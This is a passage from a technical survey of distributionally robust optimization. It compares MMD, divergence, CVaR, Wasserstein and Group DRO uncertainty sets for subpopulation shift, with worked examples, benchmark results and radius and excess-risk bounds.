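Doubling B's share requires a small radius under all three. Moving everything to B requires a χ² radius 361 times as large as doubling does, because χ² grows with the square of $\delta$. The MMD radius and the square root of χ² each grow 19-fold. If the groups are completely dissimilar, moving everything to B requires an MMD radius of 1.34, close to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, the upper limit on MMD under a Gaussian kernel.

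An MMD radius limits how many percentage points can move between two given groups, whatever their sizes, whereas a χ² radius allows fewer points for a rare group than for a common one. Suppose each radius is just large enough for the 5% group to double, with $c=0$. If the small group were only 1% of the data, the same χ² radius would let it grow to 3.3%, and the same MMD radius to 6%. If it were half the data, χ² would allow 61% and MMD 55%. Which rule is better depends on whether small groups are likely to grow by as many percentage points as large ones.

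MMD and χ² differ more sharply within a group. Suppose the 95 points of group A are identical under the kernel but have different losses, perhaps because the kernel leaves out the labels. The adversary can then put all of A's weight on the point with the largest loss at an MMD of zero, whereas the χ² divergence of this reweighting is 89. At $c=0$, the MMD ball just large enough to include the all-B distribution contains every reweighting of the 100 examples, so the worst-case risk is the largest training loss. A χ² ball of radius 19 excludes the most extreme reweightings, although it lets a single example have up to 44% of the weight.

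So far the MMD adversary could only reweight the training examples. If the learner lifts that restriction and keeps the radius at 1.34, the ball that contains the all-B distribution also contains distributions with about 97% of their mass on any one unseen point, provided that this point is dissimilar to both groups. The squared norm of $\mu_{\hat P}$ is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, so mixing the training distribution with a share $\eta$ of such a point gives an MMD of $\eta\sqrt{1.905}=1.38\,\eta$, which reaches 1.34 at $\eta=0.97$. A learner who wants to protect against a complete change of group would therefore also have to protect against nearly anything. The χ² ball of radius 19, by contrast, contains only reweightings of the 100 examples.

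The problem is milder when the shift is smaller or the groups are closer. A ball just large enough to double B's share lets the adversary move about 5% of the mass to an arbitrary far-off point. If the groups have a similarity of 0.9, the ball that contains the all-B distribution has a radius of 0.42, and the adversary can use the same mixture to put 30% of the mass on the unseen point instead of 97%. An unrestricted MMD ball suits group shift better when the groups are close to each other under the kernel and far from everything implausible.

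Wasserstein balls have a related weakness. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) argues that a single transport budget for the whole domain admits distributions that are very unlikely to have produced the data, because the adversary can use the entire budget in one region. Papagoudis and Boskos divide the domain into regions and set a separate transport budget for moving mass out of each. The adversary can still place mass on unseen points, but it can't use the budgets of distant regions on the region that matters most to the decision. They leave finite-sample guarantees for these sets to later work.

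Another compromise lets the adversary create new points, but only between existing training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each training example is a collection, such as a cloud of points from a sensor. The adversary chooses non-negative weights to mix the embeddings of neighbouring examples, and the model trains on these mixtures.

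## How do MMD and divergence sets protect groups whose share of the data changes?

If the training data carry group labels, the learner can build the uncertainty set from the groups themselves and needs no distance. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of group $g$, for $g=1,\dots,m$. The Group DRO set contains every mixture of these distributions:

$$\mathcal Q=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^m\beta_gP_g:\;\beta_g\ge0,\;\sum_g\beta_g=1\right\}.$$

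The expected loss under a mixture is $\sum_g\beta_gR_g$, where $R_g$ is the model's risk on group $g$. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest $R_g$, and the adversary can reach that value by putting all the weight on the group with the highest risk, so the worst-case risk is $\max_gR_g$. For the two speech recognisers in the first section, the worst-case risk is 20% for A and 10% for B, so Group DRO selects B whatever the shares of adults and children in the training data.

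This set allows large shifts in a few directions. It contains the distribution made up entirely of children. When children are 5% of the data, a χ² ball needs a radius of at least 19 to contain that distribution. But the adversary cannot give some children's recordings more weight than others, which it can do in the χ² ball.

### Group DRO and overfitting

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tests Group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label. Each combination of label and attribute is a group. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 portraits show blond men. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts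 it or does neither, and negation words usually signal contradiction.

With standard training settings, Group DRO helped on only one of the three. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and Group DRO second.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
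| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

The networks in the first row classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. If the loss is close to zero on every training example, a model that is optimal for the average is also optimal for the worst group. The networks failed to generalize because they had in effect memorized the 56 waterbirds on land. A much stronger penalty on the networks' weights, or a shorter training run, stopped them from fitting every example, so the two objectives led to different trade-offs. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% with ERM but stayed at 97.5% with Group DRO.

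The χ², KL and restricted MMD sets share this weakness, because they too only reweight the training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. The term makes the learner fit small groups more closely, to compensate for their larger gap between training and test loss. With the strong penalty, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

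A simpler remedy is to train on equal numbers of examples from each group. In the same study, this came close to Group DRO on the image datasets, but on MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO. For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always reproduces the DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-point example in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

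### Limiting the group weights

Protection against any mixture is excessive if the proportions can change only moderately. The learner can then limit the divergence between the new group weights $\beta$ and the training weights $\pi$:

$$\sum_g\pi_g\,f\!\left(\frac{\beta_g}{\pi_g}\right)\le\rho.$$

When the groups do not overlap, this sum equals the f-divergence between the two mixtures, because every example in group $g$ has the density ratio $\beta_g/\pi_g$. The set is the part of an ordinary divergence ball in which all members of a group have the same ratio, so the adversary can change the groups' proportions but cannot single out individual examples.

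Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, use a penalty instead of a hard limit. Their adversary maximizes $\sum_g\beta_gR_g-\nu D_f(\beta,u)$, where $u$ gives every group the same weight and $\nu$ sets how strongly departures from $u$ are penalized. With KL, the maximizing $\beta_g$ is proportional to $e^{R_g/\nu}$. For recogniser A and $\nu=0.1$, the adversary puts 83% of the weight on children. That share approaches 100% as $\nu$ goes to zero and 50% as $\nu$ grows. For a single artificial neuron with squared loss, Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best worst-group loss, even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. The result covers both KL and χ² and also holds without a penalty.

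MMD can limit group weights too. If $M_{gh}$ is the average similarity between a member of group $g$ and a member of group $h$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=(\beta-\pi)^\top M(\beta-\pi).$$

Moving ten percentage points of the data between two groups whose MMD is 0.3 shifts the mixture by an MMD of 0.03, which counts against the radius. If the groups' MMD is 1.2, the same move shifts it by 0.12. A χ² limit would depend only on the sizes of the groups. The MMD version suits a learner who expects similar groups, such as teenagers and young adults, to replace each other more readily than dissimilar ones. It also avoids the main drawback of an MMD ball, because an adversary confined to mixtures of the groups cannot place mass on implausible points. This version follows from the definitions, but the experiments described below do not test it.

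### Covering every group above a given size

A learner without group labels can still aim to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Let $Q$ be such a subpopulation, so that $P=aQ+(1-a)Q'$ for some $a\ge\alpha$, where $Q'$ is the distribution of the rest of the data. Since $aQ$ never exceeds $P$, the density ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is at most $1/a\le 1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, then $(P-\alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is a probability distribution and can serve as $Q'$, which makes $Q$ a subpopulation of share $\alpha$. These subpopulations are therefore exactly the distributions in the CVaR set, and the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data is an upper bound on the risk of each one.

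A χ² ball gives the same protection at a suitable radius. For a ratio capped at $1/\alpha$,

$$\chi^2(Q,P)=\mathbb E_P[r^2]-1\;\le\;\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[r]-1=\frac1\alpha-1.$$

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proves a guarantee of this kind with the radius $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the share of the smallest group. For a 5% group this radius is 361, although 19 is enough. For a group with share $\alpha$, KL needs a radius of $\log(1/\alpha)$, because the logarithm of the ratio of the group's density to that of the full data never exceeds that value.

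For MMD, the decomposition of $P$ gives $\mu_Q-\mu_P=(1-a)(\mu_Q-\mu_{Q'})$. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between $Q$ and $P$ is at most $\sqrt2(1-\alpha)$, and it can get arbitrarily close to this bound when $Q$ and $Q'$ are tight clusters far apart. The next table shows, for $\alpha=5\%$, the limit that covers every such subpopulation on any dataset and the weight the adversary can then put on a single one of 10,000 training examples.

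| Set | Limit needed | Largest weight on one example |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | ratio ≤ 20 | 0.2% |
| χ² | 19 | 4.4% |
| KL | 3.0 | 40% |
| MMD | 1.34 | 100% |

(The last entry assumes that the average similarity within the data is at most 0.8, which usually holds under the median heuristic.) All four sets contain every group the learner wants to protect, but they differ in what else they contain. The CVaR set contains nothing else, while the MMD ball at this radius includes almost every distribution, as the example with 95 and 5 points showed. A much smaller MMD radius may be enough on some data, for instance when all pairs of examples are about equally similar and the reweighting set is close to a χ² ball. To use a smaller radius, the learner has to know something about how the groups lie under the kernel, which CVaR does not require.

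A model can itself change the proportions of groups in its data, which gave Hashimoto and colleagues a further reason to protect unnamed groups. People for whom a product works badly stop using it, and the next version trains on fewer of them. In a 2018 simulation, they started with two groups of equal size that were equally well served, and retrained a classifier each round on the users who remained. Under ERM, small random differences grew until one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds. With χ² DRO, the minority's accuracy stayed near 80%.

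Hashimoto and colleagues' second test used text autocompletion. Paid workers used the models to help them retype tweets written in African-American or Standard American English, then rated the models. The researchers used these ratings to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. In the minority group, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share willing to continue from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly in the other group.

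### High losses without a group

These sets have a weakness, because the worst 5% of examples need not resemble a group. In the speech recogniser example, we can treat each word as an example with loss 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of words, so it equals the error rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Model A has an error rate of 4.8% and a CVaR of 0.96, while model B has an error rate of 6.2% and a CVaR of 1. Minimising CVaR therefore selects model A, which gets one in five words from children wrong.

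The same happens with χ² and KL because they also ignore where in the data the losses occur, and the error rate is all that can be learned from losses that are each zero or one. Smoother training losses, such as cross-entropy, carry more information but do not remove the problem. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their bound to be tight mainly when losses vary much more between groups than within them.

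Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, illustrate the problem with a regression. A minority of 15% has inputs between −1 and 0, and the majority has inputs between 0 and 1. The target is $|x|$, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added for the majority only, and the model is a straight line through the origin. ERM chooses a slope of 1, which gives the minority an average absolute error of 1. The majority's average error is 0.80, all of it from noise that no line could remove. A flatter line would reduce the minority's error. Yet about three quarters of the worst 15% of examples belong to the majority, because noise put their labels far from the line. The CVaR, which is the average error over that worst 15%, is about 1.9, nearly twice the minority's true risk, and much of what the learner minimizes is noise.

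Their reply is to let the adversary change only the distribution of the inputs (the covariates), while the distribution of labels for each input stays fixed. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\sup_{Q_X:\;dQ_X/dP_X\le1/\alpha}\mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\big[\mathbb E[\ell\mid X]\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb E[\ell\mid X]\big).$$

The adversary now selects inputs by their expected loss, so it can't exploit a single unlucky label. For the ERM line in the example, this gives a worst-case risk of about 1.16, much closer to the minority's true risk of 1. Duchi and colleagues call the method marginal DRO.

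$\mathbb E[\ell\mid X]$ is hard to estimate because it is an average over many labels for the same input, and most datasets have only one label per input. If several people can label each input, the learner can average over their labels. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues require the reweighting to be smooth, so that neighbouring inputs receive similar weights and the noise in their labels averages out. In the simplest version, the slope of the weight function is at most $L$. At $L=0$ all weights are equal and the method reduces to ERM, and as $L$ grows it approaches DRO over inputs and labels together. This version's guarantee covers only subpopulations whose density ratio has a slope that is also at most $L$, which excludes groups with a sharp boundary in the input space. This is one reason their final method uses a more conservative upper bound.

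In simulations from 2020 with 50 input dimensions, marginal DRO had lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than ERM or ordinary DRO once there were more than 1,000 examples. With at most ten dimensions, 500 examples were enough for a clear advantage. The assumption about labels can fail when predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend, because income may affect the outcome and differ between groups without appearing among the inputs. To handle such cases, Duchi and colleagues add a parameter for the strength of unmeasured influences. As it increases, the method becomes more like ordinary DRO.

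### Smooth weights and smooth losses

An MMD ball also uses the geometry of the data, so one might expect it to give the same protection against noise. For a reweighting adversary it does nearly the reverse. The previous section split any reweighting into patterns with amplitudes $a_j$ and with eigenvalues $\varrho_j$ that are large for slow patterns and small for rough ones. Marginal DRO with a kernel would limit the RKHS norm of the density ratio. The three limits are then

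$$\text{smooth ratio: }\sum_j\frac{a_j^2}{\varrho_j},\qquad \chi^2:\;\sum_ja_j^2,\qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2:\;\sum_j\varrho_ja_j^2.$$

Suppose the losses contain equal amounts of a slow pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 and a rough pattern with eigenvalue 0.01. As long as no weight reaches zero, a χ² adversary uses both patterns at the same amplitude. An adversary with a smooth ratio uses the rough pattern at one fiftieth of the slow pattern's amplitude, and an MMD adversary uses it at fifty times the slow pattern's amplitude.

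The four training points from the previous section can be split into two groups, one with the points at 0 and 1 and the other with the points at 2 and 3. The next table repeats the χ² and MMD figures, with the smooth-ratio limit scaled to match χ² in the first row.

| Losses at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Worst group's risk above average | Rise under χ² | Rise under MMD | Rise under smooth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
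| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.264 | 0.044 |

The first row shows the losses of a model that fails one group completely, and the second row shows those of a model that performs equally well on both groups. Group DRO and the smooth ratio penalize the first model more, χ² penalizes the two equally, and MMD penalizes the second more. At equal average loss, training with MMD would therefore select the model that fails a whole group.

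This comparison is unfavourable to MMD because the second row is so rough. As with near-duplicates, the problem shrinks if the expected loss is smooth at the kernel's scale and the labels have little noise, or if the kernel also compares labels. MMD thus relies on smooth losses, whereas Duchi and colleagues impose smoothness on the adversary.

Weights can be kept smooth by limiting their slope instead of using a kernel, and this worked better in experiments by Duchi and colleagues. They also tried an RKHS limit on the weights with Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels. Its performance declined less than that of the slope-based limits as the number of dimensions rose from 2 to 50, but it remained worse throughout. In one dimension, its loss stayed high even with large samples. They attribute this to the ideal weights jumping from zero to a constant at the edge of the worst group, which RKHS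 functions approximate poorly. The experiment provides little evidence about MMD balls, because they allow the weights to jump.

### Groups that also change internally

Group DRO assumes that each group's distribution is the same at deployment as in training. This is a strong assumption for a group with only 56 training examples, and two papers from 2025 relax it by letting each group's distribution vary within a ball around its training distribution $P_g$. The uncertainty set then contains all mixtures $\sum_g\beta_gQ_g$ in which every $Q_g$ lies within $\varepsilon_g$ of $P_g$, and the worst-case risk is the largest of the groups' own worst-case risks.

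In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the farthest that any mass has to move under the best transport plan. They measure distance in the last hidden layer of the network, where nearby points tend to have similar content, and forbid any change of label. Each example may then move by up to $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so groups with fewer examples get larger balls. They rejected f-divergences because an f-divergence ball cannot contain distributions that include new images.

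To test the method, Jo and colleagues modified three benchmarks so that the smallest group changes between the training and test sets. In CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training set and all wear them in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

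| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Balls in groups, original | Balls in groups, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The balls don't lower accuracy on the original data, and they help most where the shift lowers it most. On the shifted CelebA, the method still loses 18 points. The unexpected rise in accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds occurs because the original dataset labels three species of land bird as waterbirds. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO reached 94.1% and their method 95.1% without the shift, so both do slightly worse with it, as expected.

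In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) put a 1-Wasserstein ball around each group and tested the method on the Adult dataset, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups are the combinations of three race categories and two income labels, and the smallest has 501 of the 47,621 people. Education levels were equally frequent in the training data but had their natural frequencies in the test data. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% for ERM, 3% for a single Wasserstein ball around all the data, 56% for Group DRO, and 61% for Group DRO with a ball around each group.

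The single ball's poor result is a warning, since a distance that ignores groups gave them no protection here. The combined method's advantage over Group DRO is less certain, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of six points between runs, and Group DRO's had four. Konti and colleagues also replaced the radius with a penalty on transport, weighted by 0.0001. With a weight this small, moving a data point adds almost no penalty, so the number and size of the adversary's gradient steps probably limited the adversary more than the Wasserstein distance did.

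An MMD ball could take the place of the Wasserstein ball, since it too can contain new images, such as blond men with glasses. The norm bound would give

$$\max_g\left\{\mathbb E_{\hat P_g}[\ell]+\varepsilon_g\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}\right\}.$$

If the radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, this has the same form as the adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, but with a multiple of the norm of the loss, which depends on the model, in place of their constant $C$.

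An ∞-Wasserstein ball lets every image change, but only a little, whereas an MMD ball lets some of the mass move anywhere, and in a small group that share is large. Zeng and Lam's formula gives a radius of 0.46 for a ball that contains the true distribution of a 56-image group with 95% confidence, which lets the adversary move about a third of the group to any point in the domain. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the radius is 0.093 and the share is 6.5%. With an MMD ball, the learner would also have to bound the domain, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The Wasserstein set better describes a shift like the glasses, which changes every image in a similar way. MMD would fit better if something new replaced a small part of the group.

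### Inferred groups and the standard benchmarks

Most recent work infers the groups from the data instead of choosing a better distance. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* starts from TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts a missing column of a table from labelled rows. The method clusters the network's internal representations of each class's training rows, treats the clusters as groups, and applies Group DRO while updating only 0.016% of the parameters.

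The method raised average worst-group accuracy across five datasets from 47.9% to 72.6% without any true group labels. The gain came from the objective, because updating the same parameters to minimize average loss gave 47.3%. However, on census data from Massachusetts, where TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, the method lowered it to 70.9%.

*ProME* splits the training data into two parts according to how clearly the network assigns each example to its labelled class, and penalizes differences in risk between the parts. It then refits the last layer on validation data that do have group labels. The table compares its worst-group accuracy (%) with published figures for three other methods. CivilComments, the third benchmark, consists of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, grouped by the identities they mention. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally,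 then refits its last layer on group-balanced data.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | training, validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| DFR | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| *ProME* | validation | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

The experimental protocols differ, so small gaps between methods mean little. Still, methods that need group labels only for validation data now match or exceed Group DRO on these benchmarks. How they infer the groups seems to matter less than refitting the last layer. Four variants of *ProME* differed by 12.2 points on Waterbirds before refitting and by 1.25 points afterwards. Refitting on the training data, which contain 56 waterbirds on land, gave 73.8% instead of 92.5%.

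Protecting inferred groups protects the real groups only if each real group resembles an inferred one. *ProME* states that if the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and every real group is within total variation distance $\rho$ of some inferred group, the worst real-group risk exceeds the worst inferred-group risk by at most $B\rho$. Its experiments do not estimate $\rho$. With MMD, $B\rho$ would be replaced by the MMD between the groups times the RKHS norm of the loss, and that norm is not available for a neural network.

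*ProME* compares 14 methods, none of which uses an MMD uncertainty set, and there appear to be no published results for such a set on Waterbirds, CelebA or CivilComments. Only theory supports using MMD for groups whose share of the data changes, and much of that theory favours CVaR or marginal DRO when the groups are unlabelled.

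## What guarantees does each set give, and how large must it be?

The examples so far stated a radius, but in practice the learner has to choose one, and the right choice depends on the ball's purpose. Suppose first that deployment data will come from the same population $P$ as the training data, so the ball only has to account for sampling error.

### The coverage argument

Write $R(\theta)$ for the true risk of a model and $W(\theta)$ for its worst-case risk over the ball. By the DRO generalization principle from the first section, $R(\theta)\le W(\theta)$ whenever the ball contains $P$. The learner therefore wants a radius with

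$$\Pr\left[D(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon\right]\ge1-\delta.$$

Whether the ball contains $P$ depends on the sample, not the model. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality holds for all models at once, including the one the learner selects after seeing the data. A bound that holds with 95% probability for each model separately can fail much more often for the selected model, because selection favours models whose training loss is low by chance.

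Kuhn and colleagues separate two guarantees. The first is a number, computed from the training data, that the chosen model's true risk will probably not exceed. By the coverage argument, the minimized worst-case risk is such a number. The second is a limit on the excess risk, which is the difference between the chosen model's true risk and that of the best available model. A huge ball easily gives the first guarantee but doesn't help with the second, so the learner wants the smallest ball that still contains $P$.

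### How fast the radius can shrink

For MMD, the required radius follows from a short calculation. The mean embedding of the data is an average of $n$ independent bumps, so its expected squared error is of order $1/n$:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\mu_{\hat P}-\mu_P\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\frac{\mathbb E[k(x,x)]-\|\mu_P\|_{\mathcal H}^2}{n}\le\frac{\kappa^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa^2$ is again the largest value of $k(x,x)$. Replacing one example moves the embedding by at most $2\kappa/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent variables strays from its expectation, then gives

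$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P)\le\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the radius of Zeng and Lam from the section on reweighting, and it equals 0.109 for 1,000 examples, $\kappa=1$ and 95% confidence. Staib and Jegelka had a looser constant, which gives 0.141. A Gaussian kernel allows a slightly smaller radius, because its values are never negative and one example can move the embedding by only $\sqrt2/n$. The same argument then gives 0.086.

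The number of features does not appear in this bound, but it strongly affects the 1-Wasserstein radius, which shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d\ge3$ dimensions. Turning the sample into a continuous population means moving mass from the data points to the rest of the space, and in high dimensions most of that space is far from any data point. For the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional unit cube, the average distance from a random point to the nearest of 1,000 data points is at least 0.41, wherever the data points lie. That is about a third of the average distance between two random points. Every Wasserstein ball around such a sample that contains the population therefore has a radius of at least 0.41. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the $n^{-1/d}$ rate cannot improve in general, and uses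 the independence of the noise terms in a causal model to build a more refined set.

| Examples | MMD radius at 95% confidence | $n^{-1/d}$ for $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0034 | 0.25 |

The last column omits the constants that multiply each rate, and the two distances have different units, so we can compare how fast the radii shrink but not their sizes. Halving the MMD radius takes four times the original sample size, while halving the Wasserstein radius in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times the original.

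The MMD radius does not depend on dimension, but the penalty is the radius times the RKHS norm of the loss, and that norm can grow quickly with dimension. For example, if the loss is a Gaussian bump of height 1 with a bandwidth three quarters of the kernel's, its norm is 1.26 in one dimension, 10 in ten dimensions and 104 in twenty. With 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, the norm bound adds 1.1 to the average loss, which is more than the whole range of the loss. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the loss is very smooth at the kernel's scale.

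### Excess risk depends on the best model only

Zeng and Lam turn coverage into a limit on excess risk. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{dro}}$ minimize the worst-case risk and let $\theta^*$ minimize the true risk. The excess risk splits into three differences:

$$R(\theta_{\mathrm{dro}})-R(\theta^*)=\left[R(\theta_{\mathrm{dro}})-W(\theta_{\mathrm{dro}})\right]+\left[W(\theta_{\mathrm{dro}})-W(\theta^*)\right]+\left[W(\theta^*)-R(\theta^*)\right].$$

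If the ball contains $P$, the first bracket is at most zero. The second is at most zero by the choice of $\theta_{\mathrm{dro}}$. Only the last remains, the slack between worst-case and true risk at the best model. For any $t>0$, this gives

$$\Pr[\text{excess risk}>t]\le\Pr[P\notin\mathcal U]+\Pr\left[W(\theta^*)-R(\theta^*)>t\;\middle|\;P\in\mathcal U\right],$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set.

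When the same split is applied to ERM, the first bracket is $R(\hat\theta)-\hat R(\hat\theta)$, where $\hat R$ is the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the model that minimizes it. This difference is usually positive. Because $\hat\theta$ depends on the data, the standard analysis has to control the difference for every model that ERM might have picked, so the result depends on how rich the class of models is. DRO must instead make the ball large enough to contain $P$, which gives a bound for every model at once.

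For MMD, the slack is easy to bound. Both $P$ and the adversary's distribution lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat P$, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and

$$R(\theta_{\mathrm{dro}})-R(\theta^*)\le2\varepsilon\,\|\ell(\theta^*,\cdot)\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a best model whose loss has norm 1, Zeng and Lam's bound is 0.22. Staib and Jegelka's earlier bound depends on the largest loss norm among all candidate models, which can be infinite even if the best model has a smooth loss. If some model has zero loss everywhere, Zeng and Lam's bound is zero, so DRO finds a perfect model with probability at least $1-\delta$.

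Zeng and Lam acknowledge that the best model is unknown, so the learner usually cannot compute their bound. Enlarging the class can also change which model is best, and therefore the norm. Ordinary theory gives a tighter bound for a small class. For example, if the learner chooses between two models with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits ERM's excess risk to about 0.09 with the same 1,000 examples, however rough the losses are.

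The framework also covers 1-Wasserstein and χ² balls.

| Set | Condition on the population | Property of the best model's loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | compact domain | RKHS norm | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| 1-Wasserstein | light tails | Lipschitz constant | $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$ |
| χ² | $m$ possible outcomes | largest absolute value | $\sqrt{m/n}$ for large $m$ |

The χ² theorem needs finitely many outcomes because a χ² ball around a sample cannot contain a continuous population. It also requires

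$$n\ge\frac{10^6\,m^2}{p_{\min}^3\,\delta^2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest outcome. For a fair coin at 95% confidence, this comes to 12.8 billion tosses. The figure is a condition of the proof and tells us little about how much data a χ² ball needs in practice. Zeng and Lam suggest centring the ball on a smoothed estimate of the density when the population is continuous, but they leave explicit bounds for that case to later work.

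The MMD theorem has a restrictive condition too, since the best model's loss has to lie in the RKHS. On any domain with an interior, the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains no polynomial except zero, which rules out squared error for a linear model unless the model is perfect. Zeng and Lam therefore allow an approximation. They replace the loss with an RKHS function of norm at most $r$ and pay for the largest error of that replacement. On the unit cube, for a loss with $d$ square-integrable derivatives, they obtain

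$$2\inf_{r\ge1}\left\{C(\log r)^{-d/16}+\frac{r}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\right\},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the loss, the dimension and the bandwidth.

A larger $r$ reduces the first term and increases the second. With the best $r$, the bound shrinks roughly as $(\log n)^{-d/16}$. In ten dimensions, going from 1,000 examples to a million reduces this by only about a third, whereas $n^{-1/2}$ falls by a factor of 32. Zeng and Lam expect faster rates for losses with more structure, but the general theorem gives almost no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

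### A divergence ball can give valid bounds without containing the population

To bound a model's true risk, a ball needs only to contain some distribution under which the model's expected loss is at least as high as that risk. It doesn't have to contain the true distribution, so the coverage argument against KL and χ² balls is weaker than it would be if coverage were necessary.

Suppose a fixed model's training losses have mean $\hat R$ and standard deviation $s$. The smallest χ²-divergence of any reweighting of the data that changes the average loss to the true risk $R$ is $(R-\hat R)^2/s^2$, provided that no weight reaches zero. Multiplying this by $n$ gives the square of the standardized error, $\sqrt n\,(R-\hat R)/s$. By the central limit theorem, that square is distributed approximately like the square of a standard normal variable, which is below 3.84 with probability 95%. A χ² ball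 of radius $3.84/n$ therefore contains a reweighting with the correct expected loss in about 95% of samples, even though it never contains $P$ itself when $P$ is continuous.

This is the idea behind empirical likelihood, a method that Art Owen introduced in 1988 for building confidence intervals without assuming a parametric form. Owen used KL with its arguments reversed. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) extend the result to any smooth $f$, with radius $\rho/n$ when $f''(1)=2$. For a one-sided 95% bound, $\rho=2.71$ is enough, and the worst-case risk is then approximately

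$$\hat R+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

the textbook upper confidence limit. With 1,000 examples and $s=0.2$, it adds 0.010 to the average loss. The norm bound for an MMD ball that contains the population adds 0.109 if the loss has norm 1, ten times as much, although it holds for every model at once.

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows by simulation how conservative the coverage requirement makes the intervals. The task was to bound the expected loss of a shop that orders 30 units before it knows demand. Each of the 1,000 runs used 30 demands drawn from $k$ possible values. The target was 95% coverage, but a ball sized to contain the whole population distribution gave intervals that held the true expected loss in 99.6% of runs for $k=5$ and in all runs for $k=10$. With the smaller ball, the share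 was between 94% and 96%. The larger ball is larger than necessary because it allows for errors in all $k-1$ free probabilities, while the task is to bound only one expected value.

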